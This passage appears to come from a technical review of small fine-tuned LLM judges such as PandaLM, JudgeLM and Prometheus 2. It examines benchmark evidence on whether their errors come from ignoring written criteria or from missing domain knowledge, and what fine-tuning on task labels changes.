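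PandaLM trails GPT-4 by 42 points on SALAD-Bench, compared with 7 on PandaLM's own test. Some of that gap may again come from ties. GPT-4 is right on nearly every SALAD-Bench pair but has an F1 of only 65.6, which makes sense if the F1 averages over three verdicts and no pair is labeled "tie". Any tie verdict would then be an error. PandaLM's accuracy of 57.0% is close to the 50% expected from guessing if it always names a winner, but well above the 33% expected from guessing among three verdicts.

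JudgeLM also learned from general preferences, yet it scored 25 points higher than PandaLM, so training on general quality doesn't always make a small judge fail at safety. JudgeLM's labels came from GPT-4, which may already have favoured safe answers.

Huang and colleagues are nearly right that the fine-tuned judges fall far behind the commercial models on every aspect, but Auto-J slightly beat GPT-3.5 on HaluEval's questions. Accuracy understates the gap on ToxicChat, where Auto-J is 7 points behind GPT-4 by accuracy and 31 points behind by F1.

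### The same judges without the criterion

These low scores could come from a weak model, missing knowledge or a failure to use the criterion. To isolate the last cause, Huang and colleagues reran Auto-J and Prometheus with their original prompts, which did not mention the new criterion.

Removing the criterion made little difference on HaluEval and ToxicChat. Accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points for Auto-J and 4.1 for Prometheus, and all eight scores were slightly higher without the criterion. Huang and colleagues conclude that these two judges, like PandaLM and JudgeLM, no longer understand general instructions. The result is a particular problem for Prometheus, because its developers trained it to score answers against written rubrics.

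The exception is SALAD-Bench, where stating the criterion raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%. Auto-J apparently had not completely lost the ability to use a written criterion. However, the same paper reports a score of 72.8% for Auto-J on SALAD-Bench in a later experiment, close to its score without the criterion. Huang and colleagues may have gone back to the original prompt for that experiment, but they don't explain the difference.

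The control is useful, but it can miss effects of the criterion. Each dataset has only one set of labels, so a judge could change many verdicts and keep the same accuracy. The search for a cut-off can also hide an effect. If a toxicity instruction makes a judge score every text one point lower, lowering the cut-off by one point restores the old verdicts. SALAD-Bench required no cut-off, which may be why the criterion made a visible difference there.

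Huang and colleagues also didn't run GPT-4 or the judges' base models without the criterion. Removing it may not affect general judges either. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that removing the definition of safety from the prompt changed average accuracy by no more than about 0.02 across a mostly general set of judges. Those judges had probably learned a similar definition in training, so they didn't much need the written one. Equal scores with and without a criterion therefore can't show that fine-tuning destroyed an ability.

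### Worked examples and step-by-step prompts

Huang and colleagues tested whether adding worked examples to the prompt or asking for reasoning before the verdict improved accuracy on the JudgeLM and PandaLM test sets. The two fine-tuned judges, JudgeLM and PandaLM, did not give reasoning first when asked, so their accuracy changed by less than a point. GPT-3.5 did, and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points on one test and 5.6 on the other.

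Adding two to four worked examples to the prompt did more harm. JudgeLM's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 68.6% even on its own test. Auto-J lost 1.6 points on JudgeLM's test and 3.8 on PandaLM's. General models didn't benefit reliably either. GPT-3.5 gained 6.3 points on PandaLM's test but lost 3.2 on JudgeLM's, and GPT-4 did worse on PandaLM's.

The examples came from the training data, so they presumably illustrated the criterion the judges had already learned. This experiment can't show whether examples labelled under a new criterion would work better or worse.

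Huang and colleagues' own remedy is to send doubtful cases to GPT-4. They measure doubt by entropy, which is high when a judge spreads its probability over many possible tokens:

H = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

Here T is the length of the output and p_t(v) is the probability of token v at step t. Subtracting the base model's entropy is meant to isolate the effect of fine-tuning. On SALAD-Bench, accuracy rose from 82.8% with JudgeLM alone to 96.4% when GPT-4 judged the half of the cases JudgeLM was less certain about. Giving GPT-4 a random half would yield about 91%, so JudgeLM's uncertainty does help locate its mistakes. But a hospital that runs its judge locally for privacy may be unable to send half its cases to an outside provider.

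### Specialised judges against a small general model

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested five specialised models, mostly on criteria their developers had not planned for. One was Prometheus 2, a fine-tuned judge with seven billion parameters. The other four were safety filters: Llama Guard 3, Granite 3 Guardian and two sizes of ShieldGemma. The eight tasks included detecting personal information, successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and text that could damage a brand. The comparison model was Qwen2.5 7B, a general model not trained as a judge.

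All five specialised models had a lower average F1 than Qwen. ShieldGemma did about as well as random guessing. Llama Guard 3 partly followed the custom criteria but did poorly on brand harm. Granite 3 Guardian was the best of the five and beat Qwen on four of the six tasks within its intended use. Prometheus 2 beat Qwen only on personal information, which had 58 items.

The fine-tuned judges in this study did worse than Qwen, a general model of similar size. The result is less decisive because Qwen was the only general model with eight billion parameters or fewer to pass the study's first round, which used part of the same data. Mistral 7B, from the family on which Prometheus 2 is built, failed that round. Qwen was therefore the best small general model on these tasks, and an average one might not have beaten the fine-tuned judges.

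Format changes also complicate the comparison. Prometheus 2 gave unexpected results with custom prompts, so Biskupski and Kleber used its developers' template. They suggest that its scores were lower because it had not been trained to give yes-or-no verdicts and most tasks had no reference answer. The data are also limited, with only 534 items and labels from one annotator.

Qwen2.5 7B also usually keeps its verdict when the criterion is reversed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had it decide whether answers to medical questions met criteria written by clinicians. When they reversed the criterion and kept the answer the same, Qwen changed its verdict on only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another.

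Even a perfect judge would not change every verdict in this test. If a criterion changes from "recommends seeing a doctor" to "advises against seeing a doctor", an answer that mentions no doctor fails both. Mistral-7B wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check. In a second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that broke it. Qwen changed its verdict in only 37.7% of cases, so it often missed changes in the answers as well as changes in the criteria.

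### A new definition of safety

Alloula and colleagues come closest to the ideal test. They tested ten general models and three models fine-tuned to judge safety: Llama Guard 4, Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Human annotators had already recorded each request's topic and whether it was harmful or merely informative, so the researchers could work out the correct label under a new policy from those records without having the requests labeled again.

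Under the original policy, harmful content in any of five categories was unsafe. Variant A made all mentions of self-harm safe and all sexual content unsafe. Variant B made even neutral information about the five categories unsafe, so a request for resources on self-harm would count as unsafe. For a judge f, a request x, an old policy s and a new policy s′, Alloula and colleagues define steerability as

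steerability = the share of requests for which f(x | s′) ≠ f(x | s)

They check accuracy separately, since a changed verdict may be wrong. On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed an average of about 5% of their verdicts, although the new policies required them to change more than 15%.

To test whether the judges could interpret the new policies, Alloula and colleagues removed every mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the same requests into "category 1" and "category 2", with the same definitions as before. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts. This suggests that they could interpret the definitions but applied a fixed meaning of "unsafe".

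The neutral labels did not always make the judges more accurate. The table shows balanced accuracy on the multilingual set, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on safe items and its accuracy on unsafe items.

| Policy | Requests, safe/unsafe | Requests, 1/2 | Answers, safe/unsafe | Answers, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 68.1% | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| Variant A | 57.5% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
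| Variant B | 54.1% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 49.4% |

Under variant A, the neutral labels restored all the accuracy the judges had lost on requests. Under variant B, they barely helped on requests, and the judges' accuracy on models' answers fell to chance. Renaming the categories is therefore worth trying, but the results need to be checked against labeled examples.

Alloula and colleagues also tried a definition unrelated to ordinary ideas of safety, in which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most judges scored above 95% on texts about sports and other harmless topics, but Llama Guard and Nemotron did clearly worse. The judges then applied the same rule to the multilingual requests. None of these mentioned sport, so every request counted as safe, however harmful. Nemotron got more than 15% of them wrong, but so did three general models, the two Claude models and Tiny Aya.

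Both groups therefore showed rigidity, and two of the three fine-tuned judges showed signs of an extra problem. The general models differed widely, with GPT-5.2 consistently among the most steerable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Both date from 2025, and newer models may follow definitions better. Some rigidity may be deliberate, because a safety filter that accepted any new definition would be easy to disable.

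In the same study, giving judges facts they lacked, instead of a new definition, raised their average F1 by 0.06 on requests that contained recent slang or events.

### Training on many written criteria

If a judge ignores criteria because its training contained only one, developers could train it on many. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) applied this idea by training Prometheus 2 on 1,000 written criteria. PandaLM's prompt contained no criterion, so the model could lower its training loss without learning to use one. When the criterion varies between examples and affects which answer wins, using it helps a judge lower that loss.

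Kim and colleagues started from 20,000 instructions, each with five answers that had scores from 1 to 5 under a stated criterion. Pairing the five answers in every possible way gives ten pairs per instruction, or 200,000 in all, and the higher score decides the winner. They trained one copy of the base model to score single answers and another to choose between two, then merged the copies. In the simplest version of merging, each parameter of the final model is a weighted average:

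θ = α·θ_score + (1 − α)·θ_pair

The published model uses a more elaborate form of this. Its accuracy on pairs that humans did not rate as ties compares with that of its base model and GPT-4 as follows.

| Judge | Preference Bench | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | Auto-J test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base model) | 79.4% | 67.4% | 63.8% | 60.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 93.3% | 74.7% | 70.8% | 75.1% |
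| GPT-4 | 85.5% | 91.0% | 79.9% | 83.1% |

Prometheus 2 improves substantially on its base model on all four tests, three of which have human labels. It beats GPT-4 by 8 points on Preference Bench, an in-domain test with 200 criteria, but trails it by 16 on HHH Alignment, an out-of-domain test whose criteria include honesty and harmlessness.

None of these comparisons shows that the many criteria caused the improvement. Kim and colleagues did not train a version on the same pairs with the criteria removed, or test whether verdicts change when only the criterion changes. Mistral-7B may have improved just because it practised comparing answers. Kim and colleagues also concede that open models trained in one or two formats lose the flexibility to use others. This fits Biskupski and Kleber's explanation for why Prometheus 2, despite its training on 1,000 criteria, did poorly on a yes-or-no question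 in 2026.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on PandaLM, ran some of the missing comparisons in *RewardAnything*. They wrote 200 criteria for content, structure, tone, logic and style, trained a judge on 150 and tested it on the other 50. Four large models supplied the test labels, and two people checked each ranking.

| Version of the judge | Accuracy on unseen criteria |
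|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no judge training | 71.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with criteria | 81.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, criteria removed | 67.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with criteria | 62.3% |
| GPT-4.1, no judge training | 82.5% |

In reinforcement learning, the judge writes several evaluations of the same answers, and training makes it more likely to produce those that best match the trusted ranking. The best evidence here that a small judge can learn to follow new criteria is an eight-billion-parameter judge trained this way, which came within a point of GPT-4.1 on criteria it was not trained on.

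Supervised fine-tuning, the method used to train PandaLM, left the judge 9 points below its own base model, even though the data contained the same criteria. Yu and colleagues suggest that it memorised its examples. Varied criteria are therefore not enough by themselves. This result may not hold for every judge, because Yu and colleagues used only about 4,000 training examples (each a ranking of several answers) and started with a stronger model than Mistral-7B. The version without criteria is harder to interpret because they also removed the criteria from the test prompts, which therefore did not specify what to reward.

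The safety judge gpt-oss-safeguard fits the same pattern. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on a policy-labelling task, and Alloula and colleagues don't list it among the judges that did poorly on the ball-sports tests, unlike Llama Guard and Nemotron. A single model is weak evidence, and gpt-oss-safeguard's base model may have been easier to steer from the start.

Most of Yu and colleagues' criteria concern how an answer reads, such as whether it avoids jargon or has an encouraging tone. A judge can apply these from the text alone, but applying a criterion such as "warns of dangerous drug interactions" also requires knowledge of which drugs interact.

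## How far missing domain knowledge explains the gap

A judge that picks the dangerous answer in the warfarin example may lack the relevant drug information, or it may have it and still choose the more clearly written answer. A clinic would need to know which, because giving the judge a drug reference could fix only the first problem.

### The reference-answer test

The usual way to separate the two is to show the judge a trusted reference answer and measure target alignment again. In the patient's case, a pharmacist's reference answer would explain the risk of bleeding. A judge that lacked only that fact would now have it in the prompt and should switch from answer A to answer B.

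But a reference answer carries more than facts. If the pharmacist opens with a warning, that also hints that warnings matter. A cleaner design would add the fact and the criterion separately. The fact could be a neutral sentence, "ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin", and the criterion could be "choose the safer answer". A judge that made full use of its prompt would then choose as follows:

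| The judge's problem | Fact added | Criterion added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the fact | B | A | B |
| Rewards clarity over safety | A | B | B |
| Both problems | A | A | B |

A reference answer is closest to the last column because it can supply both at once. If target alignment rises, the reference contained something the judge lacked, but not necessarily a fact.

If alignment doesn't rise, the result is just as ambiguous, because the judge may be unable to use a reference. When Zhu and colleagues added reference answers to PandaLM-7B's prompt, its agreement with the labels fell from 68.6% to 63.8%. Adding references can't have removed knowledge from the model, so the unfamiliar prompt format is the likelier cause, and the test is weak evidence about PandaLM's knowledge.

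You can also ask the judge the patient's question directly. If it answers that ibuprofen is unsafe with warfarin and then still picks answer A, it isn't missing the fact.

### Reference answers in JudgeLM's training

Zhu and colleagues use the term "knowledge bias" for errors that arise when a judge's base model never learned what a question requires, or learned something undesirable about it. To address these errors, they use a method called reference support: they collect a reference answer for every training example, have GPT-4 judge the pair of answers again with the reference included, and train the judge on the new judgments. A second method, reference drop, removes the reference from randomly chosen examples so that the judge learns to work with or without one.

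They tested both methods on a seven-billion-parameter judge trained on 3,500 examples. The table gives its agreement with GPT-4's labels on about 5,000 pairs.

| Training | Tested without references | Tested with references |
|---|---|---|
| No references | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| References | 75.7% | 80.2% |
| Reference drop | 76.9% | 80.4% |

A judge trained and tested with references agreed with GPT-4 4.3 percentage points more often than one that never saw any. The test set is large enough that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge trained with references scored only 75.7% when tested without them, which erased the benefit, so it had to read the references while judging to gain anything from them.

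Zhu and colleagues conclude that references make up for the limits of the base model's knowledge. That is probably part of the explanation, but the labels make it hard to tell how large a part. GPT-4 changed its scores and judgments on most examples when it saw a reference. If the tests with references used these new labels, 75.9% and 80.2% measure agreement with two different sets of labels. The second set may be easier to match because GPT-4 and JudgeLM both compared the answers against the same reference. GPT-3.5 and Auto-J, which hadn't trained with references, each lost about two points when they received them.

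References can also show a judge what standard to apply. Zhu and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a developer can change what JudgeLM prefers by changing the reference, with no further training. Their results by subject are consistent with this use. References raised agreement for the largest JudgeLM (33 billion parameters) by 2.0 points on common-sense questions and 1.8 on writing, but by only 0.4 on mathematics. If references worked mainly by supplying missing facts, writing should have gained the least. These differences are weak evidence, because they are small and some subjects have only a few hundred questions.

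A reference also has to be easy to find in the prompt to be useful. Zhu and colleagues hid the reference inside unrelated paragraphs, and the 33B judge's agreement fell from 89.3% to 87.8% with 50 words of padding and to 85.6% with 400. Its agreement with no reference was 89.0%. So a clinic that pasted a page of drug guidance into the prompt might get worse verdicts than it would without the page, at least from a judge of this generation.

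### Judges that have the right answer and still err

The test works only if the judge relies on the text it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examined how judges grade answers to factual questions when the reference has been swapped for one that contradicts what they learned in training. The judges often failed to follow the reference.

In that experiment the reference was altered, and some readers might prefer a judge that doesn't follow a false reference. But the same tendency would spoil the test when the reference is right and the judge is wrong. A judge trained on careless web pages that say ibuprofen is safe with any other medicine might still rely on that claim after it is given the pharmacist's answer. Its verdict wouldn't change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that knowledge was not the problem.

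Laddha and colleagues tested small judges that were given the correct answer. The judges were 16 general models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, none fine-tuned for judging. Each judge received a question, the correct answer (with worked reasoning where it existed) and another model's solution, and had to label the solution correct or incorrect. The questions came from eight public benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning, and each judge made 64,824 judgments in each setting.

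The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.6% of the time. The strongest judges scored 92% to 97% on mathematics but only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Laddha and colleagues write that the decisive factor is "not scale but domain coverage". Their clearest example is Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 95.9% on mathematics and 58.7% on general reasoning when it had to answer in one word. That gap of 37 points shrank to about ten for Phi-4 and the Qwen3 models.

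The comparison between families supports them. Qwen3-1.7B scored 84.1% overall with quick verdicts and the much larger Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.5%. Within a family, though, size still mattered a good deal:

| Qwen3 judge | Accuracy, one-word verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | 67.9% |
| 1.7B | 84.1% |
| 4B | 87.6% |
| 8B | 89.0% |
| 14B | 89.5% |

Size seems to stop mattering at around eight billion parameters on these tasks, which is a narrower claim than the paper's. The paper explains the gap by domain coverage and suggests that Qwen2.5's training leaned heavily on mathematics, but it didn't test this explanation by varying the training data.

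Missing domain knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt contained the correct answer. Qwen3-4B also did much better when it had room to reason. It was right on 71.4% of WinoGrande questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to, when it replied with one word, and on 94.6% when it could first use up to 8,192 tokens to reason. Its parameters and the facts stored in them were the same in both runs, so the extra tokens must have helped it use what it already had.

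None of the eight benchmarks covers medicine or law, and Laddha and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to either. Developers in those fields sometimes give a judge more than a reference answer. *GreekBarBench* (2025), a benchmark for written legal reasoning, supplies annotated passages for each question that mark what the judge should look for in an answer. This is a sensible way to help a judge grade more accurately, but because it can both supply missing facts and correct a mistaken standard, it couldn't show which had been the problem.

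### PandaLM on law and biology

Wang and colleagues tested PandaLM on three specialised datasets: LSAT, from the entrance exam for American law schools, and PubMedQA and BioASQ, which contain biomedical questions. The models that wrote the answers included two chat models, Vicuna and Alpaca. GPT-4 supplied the labels because the researchers had no time to collect them from people.

| Test | PandaLM-7B | PandaLM-70B | Smallest test size that fits both scores |
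|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 47.2% | 66.0% | 53 |
| PubMedQA | 61.5% | 76.9% | 13 |
| BioASQ | 51.5% | 77.3% | 66 |
| PandaLM's general test (human labels) | 59.3% | 66.9% | 999 (actual size) |

At first sight, the results fit the missing-knowledge explanation. The small judge does badly on two of the specialised tests, and the large one, which presumably learned more law and biology, does much better. The larger model leads by less than 8 points on the general test and by 15 to 26 on the specialised tests.

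However, the tests were probably very small. Wang and colleagues describe datasets of about 1,000 questions each, but their published accuracies don't fit that size. A score out of 1,000 has at most three decimal places, and PandaLM-7B's score on BioASQ is 0.5152. The smallest number of pairs that reproduces both BioASQ scores is 66, with 34 and 51 correct. For LSAT it is 53, with 25 and 35 correct, and the PubMedQA scores require 13 pairs or a multiple of 13. Larger multiples of these numbers would also fit, so the sizes are an inference.

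If those figures are right, the 95% interval for PandaLM-7B runs from about 34% to 60% on LSAT and from 40% to 63% on BioASQ. Both intervals include its 59.3% score on the general test, so the small judge may have been no worse on specialised questions than on ordinary ones. The larger model's lead is more secure on BioASQ (17 of 66 pairs) than on LSAT (10 of 53).

LSAT is a strange test of legal knowledge because the exam is for people who haven't yet studied law. The dataset covers analytical reasoning, logical reasoning and reading comprehension, so a low score is better evidence of weak reasoning than of missing legal facts. Each PubMedQA question comes with a passage of context, which could have supplied some of the necessary facts if it was included in PandaLM's input.

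PandaLM-70B has a newer base model than PandaLM-7B, so the two judges differ in more than size. Since GPT-4 wrote the labels, the larger judge may also have scored higher partly because it shares more of GPT-4's preferences. The only human check covered 30 BioASQ samples and found that PandaLM-7B and GPT-4 both tended to favour Vicuna, a tendency two judges can share without any knowledge of biology.

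The 7B judge may also have overused a verdict that is rarely correct, which would lower its accuracy much more than its precision. Precision here is the share of a judge's verdicts of each type that match the labels, averaged according to how common each label is. On BioASQ, it was 78% for the 7B judge and 81% for the 70B judge, although their accuracies differed by 26 points. The overused verdict was most likely a tie, given PandaLM-7B's earlier record. The judge may have called ties because it couldn't tell which answer was right, which would still be a knowledge problem, or because its verdicts conflicted when the answers were swapped.

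### JudgeBench and objectively correct answers

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench to remove style from the comparison. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times, kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each. Correct answers average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561, so preferring longer answers does not help a judge. The 154 knowledge pairs come from college-level exam questions in 14 subjects, including law, chemistry and physics.

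Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders. Its verdict on a pair counted as correct if it chose the right answer both times, or chose it once and called a tie once.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 9.1% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 16.7% | 13.1% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 23.4% | 29.6% | 32.1% | 11.9% | 25.1% |
| JudgeLM-33B | 32.5% | 49.0% | 33.9% | 19.0% | 35.7% |
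| Auto-J-13B | 40.3% | 29.6% | 44.6% | 28.6% | 36.6% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 38.3% | 25.5% | 35.7% | 42.9% | 34.9% |
| Skywork 8B | 51.3% | 54.1% | 73.2% | 33.3% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 38.3% | 45.9% | 44.6% | 33.3% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |

PandaLM's 9.1% on knowledge mostly reflects the ties it gave in more than two thirds of its judgments. It also often received only part of each answer. PandaLM and JudgeLM can read at most 2,048 tokens, and many pairs were longer, so Tan and colleagues cut text from the start of both answers. They kept the ends because the final answer usually comes there. PandaLM therefore often had to compare two conclusions without the reasoning behind them, which would be difficult even for a judge that knew the subject well.

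Tan and colleagues describe most of the fine-tuned judges as scoring far below a random baseline of 50%. That baseline suits a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps the same answer when the order is reversed. A judge that guesses separately for each order will be right both times on only 25% of pairs, which is almost exactly JudgeLM-7B's score. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from inconsistency. Skywork 8B, which never called a tie, contradicted itself on 18.9% of pairs and chose correctly on 53.4%. It was right on about 66% of the pairs where it chose the same answer in both orders.

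Most of these judges did not score lowest in the knowledge column, although one would expect them to if missing knowledge were the main cause of failure. Auto-J and Prometheus 2 did better on knowledge than on reasoning, while both JudgeLM models did worse. Still, the columns differ in difficulty and in how much reasoning they require, so comparing them can't cleanly separate the two causes.

In a better comparison, Tan and colleagues asked four general models to solve the questions as well as judge the answers.

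| Model | Knowledge: solved | Knowledge: judged correctly | Coding: solved | Coding: judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7% | 50.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0% | 62.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1% | 55.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1% | 49.4% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

On knowledge questions, the models that solved the most and the fewest were also the best and worst judges. Tan and colleagues conclude that judging ability is closely tied to solving ability. This is some of the best evidence that knowledge matters, though it covers only four models and could reflect general ability rather than knowledge.

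The coding results are a counterexample. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the problems but identified the correct program in only 64.3% of the pairs. It could evidently solve many of the problems it misjudged, so it had the skill but didn't apply it to answers it hadn't written. Neither missing facts nor a preference for clear prose explains this failure well. All four models are well out of date, and the best general judges can now handle hard questions of this kind, as Claude Opus 4.6's results on JudgeBench showed.

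*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) makes a similar comparison with human examiners in law. It gave language models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes. None passed the written judgment task. GPT-4.1 scored highest, with 37 points out of 100, and the models' drafts cited provisions that don't exist. Another language model graded the written work, and its marks differed substantially from the examining committee's. A model that can't write a valid ruling is less likely to recognise one, but we can't tell from the marks alone whether the grader missed the legal errors or gave them too little weight.

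### Dietitians, psychologists and a GPT-4 judge

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compares a GPT-4 judge with ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group of experts read pairs of answers, one by GPT-4o and one by GPT-3.5, to 25 requests in its own field. For each pair, the experts chose the better answer overall, answered two narrower questions, such as which answer was more accurate or clearer, and explained their choices. The GPT-4 judge did the same, and comparing its reasons with the experts' can help explain why they disagreed. The researchers later repeated the overall comparison with people who had no special training.

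| Overall preference | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and plain GPT-4 judge | 64% | 60% |
| Experts and GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Lay people and plain GPT-4 judge | 80% | 80% |

Guessing between two answers would give about 50%, so 60% is low. But experts disagreed with one another on roughly a quarter of comparisons, so no judge could have agreed with all of them.

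The samples are small. Every agreement rate between the judge and people is a multiple of 4%, which is consistent with counting each of the 25 requests once. If so, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed agreement by a net one request per field. Szymanski and colleagues report that the difference between experts and lay people is highly significant (p < 0.0001), but counting each request once gives 31 agreements out of 50 for experts and 40 out of 50 for lay people, with a p-value of about 0.05.

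Some of the explanations were about facts. One dietitian objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates, and another thought an answer should have warned a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called one answer harmful because it used a few vague symptoms to tell someone what condition they probably had. The judge often didn't mention problems like these and instead repeated details from the request or the answers.

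Other disagreements seem to reflect different priorities. GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the experts wanted short, simple explanations that a patient could follow. One psychologist worried that too much information might cause a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder needless anxiety. These different standards of clarity can explain the disagreement without assuming that GPT-4 lacked any facts about nutrition or therapy.

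The narrower questions give a rough idea of how much missing knowledge contributed. In mental health, the plain judge agreed with the psychologists on accuracy 80% of the time, more often than on clarity (70%), professional standards (64%) or overall preference (60%). If factual errors had been the main problem, agreement on accuracy should have been among the lowest. In dietetics, agreement on accuracy was only 56%, about the same as on clarity and personalisation, so factual errors may have mattered more there. Each percentage is based on about ten comparisons, so one or two different answers could change the order.

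Even a missed factual error doesn't show whether GPT-4 lacked the fact or just didn't mention it. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that it underused the knowledge in its parameters. They could have checked by asking it separately whether the claim about carbohydrates was true. Its high agreement with lay people is also ambiguous. Lay people miss errors that a dietitian would catch, but they may also care about different things, and a model trained on their preferences could pick up both tendencies.

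### The share of errors that references remove

JudgeLM's published results allow one estimate of how much supplied information helps a fine-tuned judge. The full versions were trained on 100,000 examples with reference drop. The last column below shows how much disagreements with GPT-4's labels fall when the judge is given references, as a share of the disagreements without them.

| Judge | Agreement without references | Agreement with references | Share of disagreements removed |
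|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 81.1% | 84.1% | 16% |
| JudgeLM-13B | 84.3% | 85.5% | 7% |
| JudgeLM-33B | 89.0% | 89.3% | 3% |

Providing references removed about a sixth of the smallest judge's disagreements and almost none of the largest one's. This is consistent with larger base models already containing most of the facts in the references. It is also the most direct sign in these studies that a lack of knowledge hurts small judges in particular.

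The estimate of a sixth could be too high, because the references also convey preferences and may have come with easier labels, or too low, because a judge may ignore a reference that contradicts its training. More importantly, it comes from a test that was built in the same way as JudgeLM's training data and uses general questions, many of which need no specialised knowledge, so the share might be far larger for drug interactions. Alloula and colleagues separated the effect of knowledge from that of preferences by supplying missing facts without changing the definition of safety, but they tested mostly general models.

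Missing knowledge has been shown to explain a modest part of the errors that one small fine-tuned judge makes on familiar kinds of questions. There is no usable estimate for PandaLM, because its human test set left out the items that needed extra knowledge. Measuring the effect in a field such as medicine would require labels from specialists, prompts that add the missing fact and the grading criterion separately, and a small judge trained to use references. It is a separate question whether training on specialists' labels could supply the missing knowledge instead.

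## What fine-tuning a judge on task data changes

Suppose a clinic's pharmacists label a few hundred pairs of answers for safety, and the clinic uses the labels to train its judge model further. If the judge picked the dangerous warfarin answer because it rewards clear prose, the new labels should correct that fairly quickly. If it lacked the information that ibuprofen and warfarin are dangerous together, the labels will help only if the training examples contain that fact or the base model already encodes it.

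### What the labels can teach

A judge learns whatever helps it predict the recorded outputs. The output format is easy to learn because it is the same in every example. A criterion such as "prefer the answer that warns about risks" is also fairly easy, because one rule explains many of the verdicts.

A single fact usually explains very few verdicts. The judge could learn about ibuprofen and warfarin from the warfarin pair, since the winning answer mentions the danger, but that example contains nothing about other drugs. A list of 500 drugs has 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 possible two-drug combinations, and 300 training examples can cover only a tiny part of them. Written explanations can add more, because the judge also learns to predict their words. A pharmacist might explain that ibuprofen and similar painkillers raise the risk of bleeding with any blood thinner, which covers dozens of combinations.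 The base model may also contain information about an interaction but not use it when comparing answers. In that case, verdicts alone might be enough to teach the judge to use it.

Fine-tuning should therefore raise target alignment most when the judge has the facts but applies the wrong criterion, and consistency may hardly change. Accuracy is 1/2 + c·(q − 1/2), where c is swap consistency and q is the share of consistent pairs on which the judge is right. Suppose the clinic's judge starts at c = 0.80 and q = 0.55, which gives an accuracy of 0.54. If training teaches it the criterion, q might rise to 0.80 with no change in c, and accuracy would be 0.74. If training only makes its verdicts more consistent, c might rise to 0.95 with no change in q, and accuracy would still be about 0.55.

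Performance on the old task depends on how often the two sets of labels conflict. In the earlier example of a copy editor and a doctor, a judge that learns the doctor's labels perfectly must disagree with the editor on 30% of the pairs, unless the prompt states which criterion to use. If the labels rarely conflict, performance on the old task may not drop at all.

### JudgePanel before and after adaptation

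In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a judge before and after training it on a few hundred examples from a new domain. Their judge is based on Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. They first trained it for general use on about 8,500 transcripts in which a panel of larger models discusses two answers, and then used reinforcement learning.

For the new domains they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the model's existing weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. If W is a matrix of weights with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

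W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α scales the correction. Training changes only A and B. Qian and colleagues set r to 16. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, that means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. Each adaptation took about five minutes on eight high-end graphics processors.

The judge was adapted separately for four benchmarks, using 200 to 500 examples from related datasets each time. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors, and PPE contains human preferences in many languages.

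| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right in both orders, before | Right in both orders, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 74.45% | 77.93% | 67.98% | 69.61% |
| RewardBench | 91.33% | 93.33% | 89.21% | 90.00% |
| RM-Bench | 87.54% | 89.99% | 89.54% | 89.78% |
| PPE | 45.61% | 46.69% | 35.45% | 36.62% |

All the scores rose slightly. The largest gain in accuracy, on JudgeBench, was about 22 of 620 pairs. On the first three benchmarks, the share of pairs the judge got right in both orders rose less than accuracy did. One of the RM-Bench figures must be wrong or cover different pairs, because a judge can't be right in both orders more often than it is right in one.

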